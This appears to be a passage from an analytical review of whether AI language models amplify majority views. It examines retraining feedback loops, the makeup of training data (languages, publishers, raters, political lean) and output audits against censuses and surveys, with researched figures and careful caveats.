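Suppose the model's bias has stopped changing from round to round, and its output is E points more biased than human data. If people supply a fraction f of the new examples, those examples have an average excess of (1 − f)E, because only the model's share carries the extra bias. Training adds at most δ points per round, so E ≤ (1 − f)E + δ, and therefore E ≤ δ/f. If training adds one point per round and people supply a fifth of the new data, the total growth cannot exceed five points. If people supply half, it cannot exceed two.

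In the district, an AI that starts from 85% town text and adds at most one point could reach 90%, just under the level at which it starts to amplify the town's influence. The guarantee holds only if δ doesn't grow with the dataset and new human examples keep the original proportions. With no new human data, f is zero and there is no limit.

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop in three settings. In the first, a classifier sorted small images into ten categories, and half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images it labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The classifier always chose the most likely label, but most of the images were easy to recognize, so its choice seldom depended on which category was more common. In addition, classifiers that fit their training data exactly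 tend to reproduce its proportions even on hard cases.

The second setting was less stable. The model labeled the people and objects in photographs, and the researchers followed activities in which about 70% of the people in the data were women. The first model already labeled 90% as women, so δ was about 20 points. When people supplied a fifth of the new labels, the bound was 100 points, which is useless because it allows any percentage. After 16 rounds, the model labeled 97% as women, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Activities with more men shifted towards men in the same way.

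Most of that increase happened before any feedback. The first round of training took the majority from 70% to 90%, and the next 16 rounds added at most 7 points. Retraining prolongs a distortion that ordinary training creates, so preventing the first increase would have done more than adding human labels later.

In the third setting, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, either by sampling or by beam search, which looks for the most likely whole continuation. The model supplied 80% of the new data. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, an increase that exceeded the bound.

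The researchers also measured toxic language, which made up 23% of the original sentences and appeared in 14.5% of the first models' completions. The rate was unchanged after 13 rounds of sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search. The less common kind of text became rarer, which was desirable in this case.

### Fairness collapse

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar loop with a more recent language model. They used the term "fairness collapse" for growth in social bias that begins before a model's general performance clearly deteriorates.

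The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from the dataset Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became its next training set. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. They either kept training the same copy of the model or started each round from a fresh copy.

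After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions. For each of 28 professions, the researchers measured how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women, then combined the differences into one gap. After the first training on human text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points, and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

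| Later training text | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again, four more rounds | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued biographies, same copy, five rounds | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Whole biographies, same copy, five rounds | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Continued biographies, fresh copies, five rounds | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Whole biographies, fresh copies, five rounds | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

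In the first row, the control, the model trained only on human biographies and still lost general knowledge, so most of that loss in the second row probably comes from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. The gap between men and women grew only when the model trained on its own writing. With continued biographies and the same copy, the gap rose to 15.8 points after just one round, while the MMLU score hardly moved.

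The results are less consistent than the name suggests. In the third row, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting value as the model's general knowledge dropped to the level of guessing. On CrowS-Pairs, a separate test of gender stereotypes, the model in the second row preferred the stereotypical sentence 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end.

A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean that the majority gained. Women make up about 91% of the nurses in the test data. In the second row's experiment, the model was less accurate for male nurses than for female ones, and the gap grew from 9 points to 43 after five rounds. That fits the idea that the model amplifies the majority. Among the six professions with the most unequal numbers of men and women, accuracy also shifted in favor of women for dietitians and paralegals, who are mostly women. But it shifted the same way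 for rappers, DJs and surgeons, who are mostly men. For rappers, the men's advantage shrank from 15 points to 5.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that retraining reinforces associations already present in the biographies. The results for nurses and several other professions support this, but the combined results for the six most unequal professions look more like a general shift towards women. The study shows that retraining on a model's own writing can widen gender differences that retraining on human writing leaves unchanged, but it is much less clear whether the larger group in each profession gains.

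### Model collapse and the value of original text

Fairness collapse takes its name from model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. As Proskurina and colleagues recount, models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output move further and further from the original data, and rare events disappear first.

A minority view can disappear this way even if every model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model writes 100 passages, the next model learns only from those and writes 100 more, and so on. If 5% of the original passages warn about the road, the expected share stays at 5% in every round. But the number varies by chance, and once it reaches zero, no later model can recover the warning. The warning has a 95% chance of eventually vanishing, and it takes about 40 rounds on average until only one view remains. With 1,000 passages per round, it takes about 400. Very rare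 knowledge can disappear much sooner. A fact that appears in one passage in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 1,000.

This argument assumes that each model's output replaces all earlier training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that developers can accumulate data instead. Original passages that stay in the training set can't vanish by chance. Proskurina and colleagues cite them and others for the finding that enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse. According to later work, the outcome depends on how the models generate the new text and how much human text remains.

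Keeping human text in the training data makes it easier to stop the minority view from disappearing than to preserve its share. Suppose 85% of human writing about the road comes from the town, and each new model trains on a mixture of fresh human writing and the previous model's answers. The table shows the town's eventual share of the answers at three temperatures, assuming each model learns the mixture perfectly.

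| Human share of the training text | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| 50% | 85% | 96% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 85% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0% | 85% on average, until chance eliminates one view | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, even a modest amount of human text in the training data keeps the town's view at 85% of answers. At 0.7, training on half human text preserves the farmers' view, but in only 4% of answers instead of 15%. To protect the farmers' share, a developer would have to change how the model generates answers as well as keep the original data.

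Both the table and Taori and Hashimoto's bound assume that fresh human text keeps its original proportions. If farmers consult the AI and then write that the road is safe, the share of human-written text in the data still looks high enough, but that text shifts towards the townspeople's view. Calibration would not correct this, because the model would reproduce proportions that earlier models had already changed.

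## Audits of training data: who is in it and whether that predicts what models say

Whether an AI amplifies a majority depends heavily on α, the majority's training weight. Developers of leading models rarely publish enough to calculate it, so researchers estimate it from web crawls, open datasets and the text that models generate. They find that the most overrepresented groups, such as English speakers, are often minorities of the world's population. Models with open training data mostly lean the same way as their data, but the published correlations aren't enough to tell whether the models amplify that lean.

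### English in the crawl and in the models

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) identified the language of 100,000 of its longer pages. To estimate the mix of languages in the data developers kept, Takase and Honda had open-weight models write 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt, then identified the language of each passage.

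They checked the method on Llama 2, for which Meta published each language's share of the training data. The estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. This supports the estimated order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

The table shows their figures alongside the shares of internet users that *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) takes from the International Telecommunication Union and an undated estimate for the whole web from OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*.

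| What was counted | English | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 25.9% | 19.4% | *Whose Facts Count?* |
| Pages on the whole web | 20.1% | 19.0% | OBDILCI |
| Longer pages in Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | Takase and Honda |
| Text generated by Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | Takase and Honda |
| Text generated by Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | Takase and Honda |
| Text generated by Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | Takase and Honda |

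Estimates of the English share of the web differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, but it counts sites, whereas OBDILCI counts pages. If OBDILCI's estimate is right, the English share doubles from the web to the crawl, then rises by more than two thirds from the crawl to the models.

English speakers make up only 18% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), but they are the dominant group in the data. The danger for the world as a whole is therefore that AI transfers influence from the majority to a minority.

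The theory's two-group formulas also cover this case. With the district's values (h = 5, a reliance of 0.3 and a retention of 0.5), a group with 18% of the population has 8% of the influence without AI, because segregation reduces the smaller group's influence. If it supplied 90% of the AI's data, it would have 50% of the influence. With Common Crawl's 43%, it would have 26%. Under equal reliance, overrepresenting a minority always raises its influence, but overrepresenting a majority may not.

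This calculation assumes that everyone reads the same answer, but a model's answers can depend on the language of the question. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese text probably counts for much more than 3% or 20% in answers to questions asked in Chinese.

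English speakers differ in their beliefs. Whether AI amplifies a majority within the United States or Nigeria depends on who writes the English text, and language counts don't identify the writers.

### Who writes the text and whose text survives

Developers use Wikipedia to train language models (Pew Research Center, 2026), and it is one of the few large sources whose contributors have answered surveys. Women are about half of the population, but they were 8.5% of editors in the *Editor Survey Report April 2011* (2011). A 2008 survey of 43,793 contributors found 13% women and 86% men, according to Wikipedia's article *Wikipedia community*. Both surveys are at least 15 years old and depend on who chose to answer. *Wikipedia community* also reports that, as of April 2026, about 633,000 accounts had made an edit in the previous 30 days, or roughly one for every 13,000 people alive.

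Wikipedia also affects which other pages a model is trained on. Developers often train a small classifier to recognize "high-quality" text and discard pages that score badly. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 such filters. The one used for Google's PaLM model learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and selected web pages from the rest of Common Crawl. A filter like this may discard a farmer's blog post about the flood because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia.

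*AboutMe* (2024) recounts a test in which a copy of GPT-3's quality filter was run on high-school newspapers and was more likely to accept text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. The image-and-text audit *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarizes a similar finding about C4, a version of Common Crawl filtered with a list of banned words. The filtering was more likely to remove mentions of marginalized groups. Those mentions may come from people outside those groups, so removing them isn't the same as removing the groups' own writing.

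In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one quality filter discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of the sentences that other methods had flagged as harmful. Some developers don't use quality filters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites the datasets RefinedWeb and Dolma as examples and calls the benefit of quality filtering an open question.

Publishers can also withhold their text from training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had classified. In September 2025, 58.0% of the neutral outlets disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. If most readers are moderate, these choices reduce the majority's weight in the training data.

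Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl. The share of hyperpartisan right-wing text rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and of hyperpartisan left-wing text from 18.9% to 22.4%. These are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets, since they are far too high for the web as a whole. Blocking may explain only part of the change, because the web and the crawl also changed over those five years.

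### Who supplies the ratings

Far fewer people rate answers for preference tuning than write web pages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares three public preference datasets. HH, an early and widely used dataset from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of about 1,470 each, all in English. PRISM has 1,500 raters, but only 1% of its comparisons are not in English. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English. Its raters are in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which together have about a quarter of the world's people.

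Ordinary users supply ratings too. *Whose Facts Count?* sampled 600 conversations from a site where visitors compare chatbots. English accounted for 76.3% of them, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

Commercial raters may be quite different people. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, most aged 20 to 40. Thirty-three of the workers had checked user preferences, and 51 said they had worked directly for OpenAI. The researchers recruited them through a workers' collective, so the survey can't show what share of all raters live in Kenya. Some developers also use a language model as the judge. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that this moves decisions from the raters to whoever writes the judge's instructions.

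### Comparing open corpora with the models trained on them

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with open training data. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the tuning documents had a political leaning.

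They then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment. A dataset's stance on an issue is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in different wordings, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column of the table shows how closely the two sets of stances correlated across the eight issues.

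| Dataset | Model and stage | Left-leaning share of the documents with a leaning | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 64% | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 62% | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 69% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 72% | 0.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 86% | 0.96 |
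| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference tuning | 82% | 0.93 |

The correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. The other correlations are high, but they don't measure amplification. If the data's stances on three issues were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the model's were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model would be three times as one-sided as its data.

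The correlations also don't show which data influenced the models. The pretraining datasets' stances correlate with each other at an average of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. OLMo 3's tuning data leans the same way as its pretraining data, which makes their effects hard to separate. The datasets may also lean further left than the table shows, because language models labeled them, and in a test on news articles those models recognized 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

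These percentages can't be compared with a single population share, because the authors come from many countries and the left is a majority in only some of them.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, instead attribute bias to tuning. They asked seven open-weight models, before and after tuning, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. To remove effects of wording, they also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably. Before tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with a score equivalent to choosing it 46% of the time. After tuning, its score was equivalent to choosing China 95% of the time.

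In six of the seven families, tuning moved the model's view of China in the direction you would expect given the developer's home country. Six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), though a test that also used the size of the shifts gave p = 0.03. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China.

Qwen's near neutrality before tuning would suggest that its pretraining data had little effect if that data was mainly Chinese, as Bladon and Bent describe it. But Takase and Honda estimate that the data for a smaller Qwen 2.5 model was 78% English and 16% Chinese, and near neutrality is less surprising if the data was mostly English. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that untuned models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't bring out. Although they blame humans in their title, they did not examine who rated the answers or wrote the tuning examples.

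The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ceron and colleagues found that untuned models mostly took the same sides as the tuned ones, but weakly. Tuning can strengthen a lean that pretraining created or introduce one on subjects where the developer has its own view.

### What happens when researchers change the data

An experiment can separate the data's effect from everything else that differs between models. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 on government-scripted Chinese news. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. If the articles had no effect, this figure would be about 50%. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and random Chinese web text also made answers more favorable, but less so.

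The result shows that training data can shift a model's stance. It doesn't show how much the same articles would shift it in an ordinary training run, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text and the new articles came at the end of training.

State-coordinated text reaches real training sets. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset, to articles that the state had scripted or selected. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. A source can therefore make up a small share of a dataset but a much larger share of its text on one topic. A coordinated source also needn't represent many people, and its errors, like the blogger's, don't cancel out in a large population.

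### Why a count of documents is not a training weight

Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a count by website would have missed most of the state's text. Copying is one of several reasons a group's share of documents can differ from its training weight. The table uses invented figures to trace the district's pages through a training process.

| Step | Town | Farms | Town's share |
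|---|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Half of the town's pages are copies, and the developer removes them | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| A quality filter keeps 60% of town pages and 30% of farm pages | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| Words, if town pages average 1,000 and farm pages 500 | 240,000 | 30,000 | 89% |
| The developer trains twice on a travel guide that supplies half of the town's words | 360,000 | 30,000 | 92% |

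The first and third rows have the same percentage for different reasons. Only the last row exceeds 90.3%, the point at which the AI begins to amplify the town's influence under equal reliance.

Real developers weight their sources just as unevenly. OLMo 3's pretraining used 90% of its computation on 4.05 terabytes of Dolma 3 and the other 10% on 180 gigabytes of Dolmino 3, so each gigabyte of Dolmino 3 got about two and a half times as much computation as a gigabyte of Dolma 3. The fine-tuning set is only 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of Dolma 3, but it teaches the model how to answer questions. A total count of documents across these stages would barely reflect the fine-tuning set's 86% left-leaning share.

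A more meaningful training weight would measure how much the answers change when a group's text is added or removed. Measuring this requires retraining, so small experiments like the one on Llama 2 can be more informative than very large counts.

### Attempts to change the mix

Common Crawl started a project in December 2024 to reduce the overrepresentation of English in its crawl, but progress has been slow. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported in 2025 that 67 people had helped add about 4,700 web addresses in other languages. The crawler can find more pages from each address, but the archive contains billions of pages.

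Developers can instead continue a model's training in another language. Takase and Honda examined a version of Llama 3.1 trained on another 210 billion tokens of Japanese, on top of an estimated 274 billion. Its score on one test of Japanese cultural knowledge rose from 31% to 58%. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on only 18 billion extra tokens scored slightly lower than the original on the same test.

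Across the models, cultural knowledge scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese, so each doubling of that computation added about the same number of points. A model's knowledge of a group seems to depend on the amount of text in the group's language, even when English dominates the data. This is encouraging for questions of fact, but the tests didn't measure whose opinions the models express.

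A more varied set of raters is not enough for preference tuning if all the answers they can choose from are alike. Zhang and colleagues found that four answers sampled from a typical model included one that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief, only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers at once, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They then fine-tuned models to favor particular values. When the rater chose among ordinary answers, the tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value only about as often as chance. When it chose among the more varied answers, the tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The rater was a language model, and a language model also scored the results, so the experiment shows what raters with those values could teach a model but doesn't measure the effect of recruiting people in five countries.

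*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used surveys instead of new raters. It turned answers from the nationally representative Integrated Values Survey into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries. Training on these brought models closer to the target countries' values, cutting the average error by up to 27.7% relative to strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the tuned models' answers more representative of their national values.

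A model tuned for Indian users has the same drawback as a personal AI, because Brazilians learn nothing from it. With a shared model, the developer would still have to choose how much weight to give each country. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' results, the best weights depend on segregation and reliance as well as population.

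## Audits of outputs: whether models overstate majority views

In most of the audits in this section, models' answers concentrate on one option more than people's do, but that option isn't always the majority's. Because these audits count a model's answers, researchers don't have to estimate its training data, but they do need the right proportions to compare the counts with. They can compare the people in a model's stories with a census, and the opinions it gives with a survey. When researchers give a model every opinion themselves, they know exactly how many people hold each one.

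### Births, weddings and deaths in India

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for a 500-word story, and the researchers identified each story's religion from details such as deities and places of worship. The other half also asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant.

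Each prompt came in three versions, and the model answered each version 100 times. The plain version did not include the model's earlier stories. The other two included them and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers then compared the stories with the 2011 census and official caste lists.

India's government places about 25% of people in the Scheduled Castes, 9% in the Scheduled Tribes and 35% in the Other Backward Classes. The remaining third or so belong to the General castes, which have the highest social standing. The General castes are a dominant group but not a majority, so only the results on religion are direct evidence about majorities.

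| Stories | Prompt | General castes' excess over their population share |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Plain | From 34 points (Odisha) to 54 points (Uttar Pradesh) |
| Deaths | Plain | From 23 points (Tamil Nadu) to 57 points (Uttar Pradesh) |
| Births in Uttar Pradesh | Asking for variety | 43 points |
| Weddings | Asking for variety | 22 points in Uttar Pradesh, 26 points in Tamil Nadu |

Asking for variety had uneven effects. Asking for "another" birth story reduced the overrepresentation of General castes in all four states, but left them below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha. Asking for "a different" one brought their share in Rajasthan close to the census figure, but they remained overrepresented in the other three states.

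Stories from the plain prompts overrepresented Hindus, India's majority, in every state and for every ritual. Asking for variety made little difference in three of the states. In Odisha it produced more stories about tribal religion but hardly any more about Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population. Many of the tribal stories did not name a tribe, and invented caste names were most common in Odisha, at 18.2%. A model can therefore write more about a group without conveying much real knowledge about it.

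### Whether the stories exceed the training data

Seth and colleagues go further and infer that GPT-4 Turbo has a "winner-take-all" quality, in which a small lead in the training data becomes near-total dominance of the output. They could not observe the training data, but they argue that missing data alone can't explain why Muslims are almost absent from the stories, because sources such as Wikipedia contain plenty of text about Indian Muslims.

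That argument shows that the share in the data isn't zero, but not how large it is. Also, only some of the text about Muslims in India is relevant. Writers may specify "a Muslim wedding" but call a Hindu one "a wedding in Rajasthan", much as captions tend to mention an engineer's gender when she is a woman. If so, a model that reproduced its data perfectly would answer a prompt that names no religion mostly with stories about Hindus.

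The researchers left the temperature at its default of 1, which doesn't sharpen the model's probabilities. If the majority view is in fact more common in the output than in the data, the excess probably arose during training. Preference tuning, for example, can make a model give the same answer nearly every time even when raters only modestly prefer it.

One of their own results fits poorly with winner-take-all. The stories contained far more marriages between the broad caste categories than India does. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picks the bride's and groom's castes independently, in which case the rate of mixed marriages would be

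mixed marriages = sum over groups of p(1 − p)

where p is a group's share. They found that population shares fitted the output fairly well. Leaving out the Scheduled Tribes, as they did, national shares give a rate of about 66%. If the General castes took 95% of the roles, it would be about 10%. However, a prompt that mentions caste may also invite a plot about caste, and many of the wedding stories were about couples overcoming social barriers.

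The audit therefore shows that the model amplifies the majority view well beyond its share of the population, but it does not establish whether the model amplifies that view beyond its share of the training data. The audit covers only one model, prompted only in English.

### Summaries of known opinions

Summaries allow a cleaner test, because the model is given every opinion before it writes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a benchmark with ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and social media. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged how well a summary represented it, and whether the summary was informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking.

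The researchers trained a small model on these judgments to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a summary. They then used it to compare 18 models as summarisers. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 Mini scored highest.

To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined minority opinions in two ways, and under both definitions these opinions scored lower on representativeness.

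| Definition of a minority opinion | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The writer believes that most Americans disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| The text is unusual compared with similar opinions | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| Randomly chosen opinions, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The judge's 0-to-1 scale comes from human ratings stretched over eight points, so a gap of 0.08 equals about two thirds of a point on the original five-point rating, and a gap of 0.02 equals less than a fifth of a point.

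Neither definition identifies the smaller side of a debate. The first relies on people's own sense of whether others agree with them, which can be wrong. Some who said they were in the minority had written that they weren't sure and needed more data, which is a common view. The second takes the most unusual tenth of the texts within each stance on tariffs, so the "minority" includes both supporters and opponents. One of the supporters argued that tariffs restart conversations about race. The two groups overlap by less than 10%.

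Even with a perfect definition, lower scores from a minority would not establish amplification. Suppose a district is 80% townspeople and 20% farmers, and each person scores a summary by the share of it that expresses their view. If the summary follows the population split exactly, each townsperson gives it 0.8 and each farmer gives it 0.2. The scores differ by 0.6, even though the summary does not amplify the majority relative to its share of the population. To detect amplification, the researchers would have to measure how much of the summary expresses each group's view.

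The judge adds further uncertainty because its scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next-best model). Its ranking of the five original summarisers on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but two random rankings of five would agree at least that well about one time in six. The judge might also score unusual texts lower because it interprets them less accurately. The random control doesn't rule this out, since randomly chosen texts aren't unusual.

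### A mediator that gave dissenters extra weight

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that writes a statement a divided group can endorse. They measured how much weight each side received in these statements. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five.

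Each person writes an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system simulates an election from these predicted rankings and shows the group the leading drafts. Members then vote, write critiques of the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

To measure the minority's weight, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and found the direction from "agree" to "disagree". They then measured where the group's statement fell along that direction, between the average positions of the majority and the minority. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at 0, a statement at 0.64 gives the minority a weight of 0.36.

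Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their average share, and 0.36 in the revised statements, which followed the critiques. The excess of 0.07 is a little over twice its standard error of 0.03. Reports that the machine gave dissenters extra weight are therefore correct only for the revised statements.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that this happens because the first statement leans towards the majority, so the minority has more to object to, and the revision responds to those objections. The system receives the critiques only after the first round. The voting rule doesn't explain the result, because every member's vote counts equally in both rounds. Equal votes also don't protect a minority, since three people who prefer the same draft can outvote the other two.

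The explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly. In the closest experiment, people preferred statements from a version of the machine that saw the critiques to statements from a version that did not. This shows that critiques make statements more acceptable, but not that they caused the extra weight.

A developer could also favor minorities through the voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the system tried several ways of combining preferences, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Equal votes don't help people whose rankings the model predicts wrongly, and the paper warns that its predictions may be less accurate for some people, for example those who write in non-standard English.

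The measure of weight has limits too. According to the 2026 paper, common ground is often a new idea that doesn't lie between the original positions. The positions the researchers inferred from people's texts also correlated at only 0.64 with the positions people reported. Outside raters compared the machine's first statements with those of human mediators. They thought the machine captured the majority's view better and saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

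*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a broader criticism that endorsement alone is a poor measure of good deliberation, and that people should also be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said. A farmer might endorse a statement about the road without noticing that it leaves out the flood.

Although the statements gave minority views more than their share of weight, opinion still moved towards the majority. Across the main experiments, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one of them, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase when people read each other's opinions without a mediator, so the movement wasn't just a result of hearing other views.

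These results don't contradict the benchmark. In the benchmark, models write each summary once, and nobody can object to a draft. The Habermas Machine is specially trained for its task and includes a round of objections, and its researchers compared the weight of two sides instead of scoring individual opinions. Both studies also test what a model does with a list of opinions it is given, which a chatbot answering from memory doesn't have.

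### Comparing models with surveys

Most audits of chatbots' opinions give a model multiple-choice questions from a survey and compare its answers with people's. Two datasets from 2023 established the method. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, uses Pew Research Center polls of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, uses international surveys.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main findings of two earlier projects. Models tended to be closer to Western values than to others, and how well they matched Americans varied with education, religion and social class. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to the groups its raters came from. Both projects also found that people's answers varied more than the models' did, which is the finding most relevant to whether models overstate majority views.

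*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) measured this loss of variety within small groups. The researchers took 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens. They told each model to answer as a person with each combination of traits, then recorded the probability it gave to each answer on abortion and immigration. The table shows how many of the 395 groups had one answer with more than 95% support.

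| Source of answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | Nearly 100% |

The survey's figures are probably too high because its 6,475 respondents averaged about 16 per group, and a group with one respondent is unanimous by definition. On abortion, the most common answer averaged 77% support when every group counted equally, but 56% when larger groups counted for more. Real opinion is therefore more divided than the first row suggests, and the models exaggerate agreement by more than the table shows.

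Models can also overstate a minority view. About half of the survey's respondents said that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. GPT-4 overstated support for that answer when the researchers gave it no personal details, or up to three. When they specified sex, race, education and religion together, then combined the results for all the groups to represent the same population, its main answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Only 23% of respondents had chosen that answer.

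Li and colleagues propose that models concentrate on one answer because training rewards accuracy. Suppose a share p of people hold a view and a model expresses it with probability q. Its chance of matching a random person is

chance of a match = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If more than half of people hold a view, a model is most likely to match a person's answer by always giving that view. With a 60% majority, it would match 60% of people this way, compared with an average of 52% if it gave the majority's view 60% of the time and the minority's view 40% of the time.

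The argument that models amplify the majority view is correct for a model rewarded each time its answer matches a person's, because always giving the most common answer earns the most reward. Pretraining instead favors reproducing the proportions of views in the training data, so the argument fits preference tuning better. Because the study tested only tuned models, it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of preference tuning.

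### What a model knows and what it answers

A model may report that opinion is divided and still give one answer nearly every time. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested this by asking for the same information in two ways. It recorded the probability of each answer when the model chose on behalf of a group, and it also had the model write out what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

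In tests of three open-weight models on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, the most likely choice differed from the answer with the highest stated percentage on 37% of questions. The rate was about the same, 38%, when the models were not told to answer for a group.

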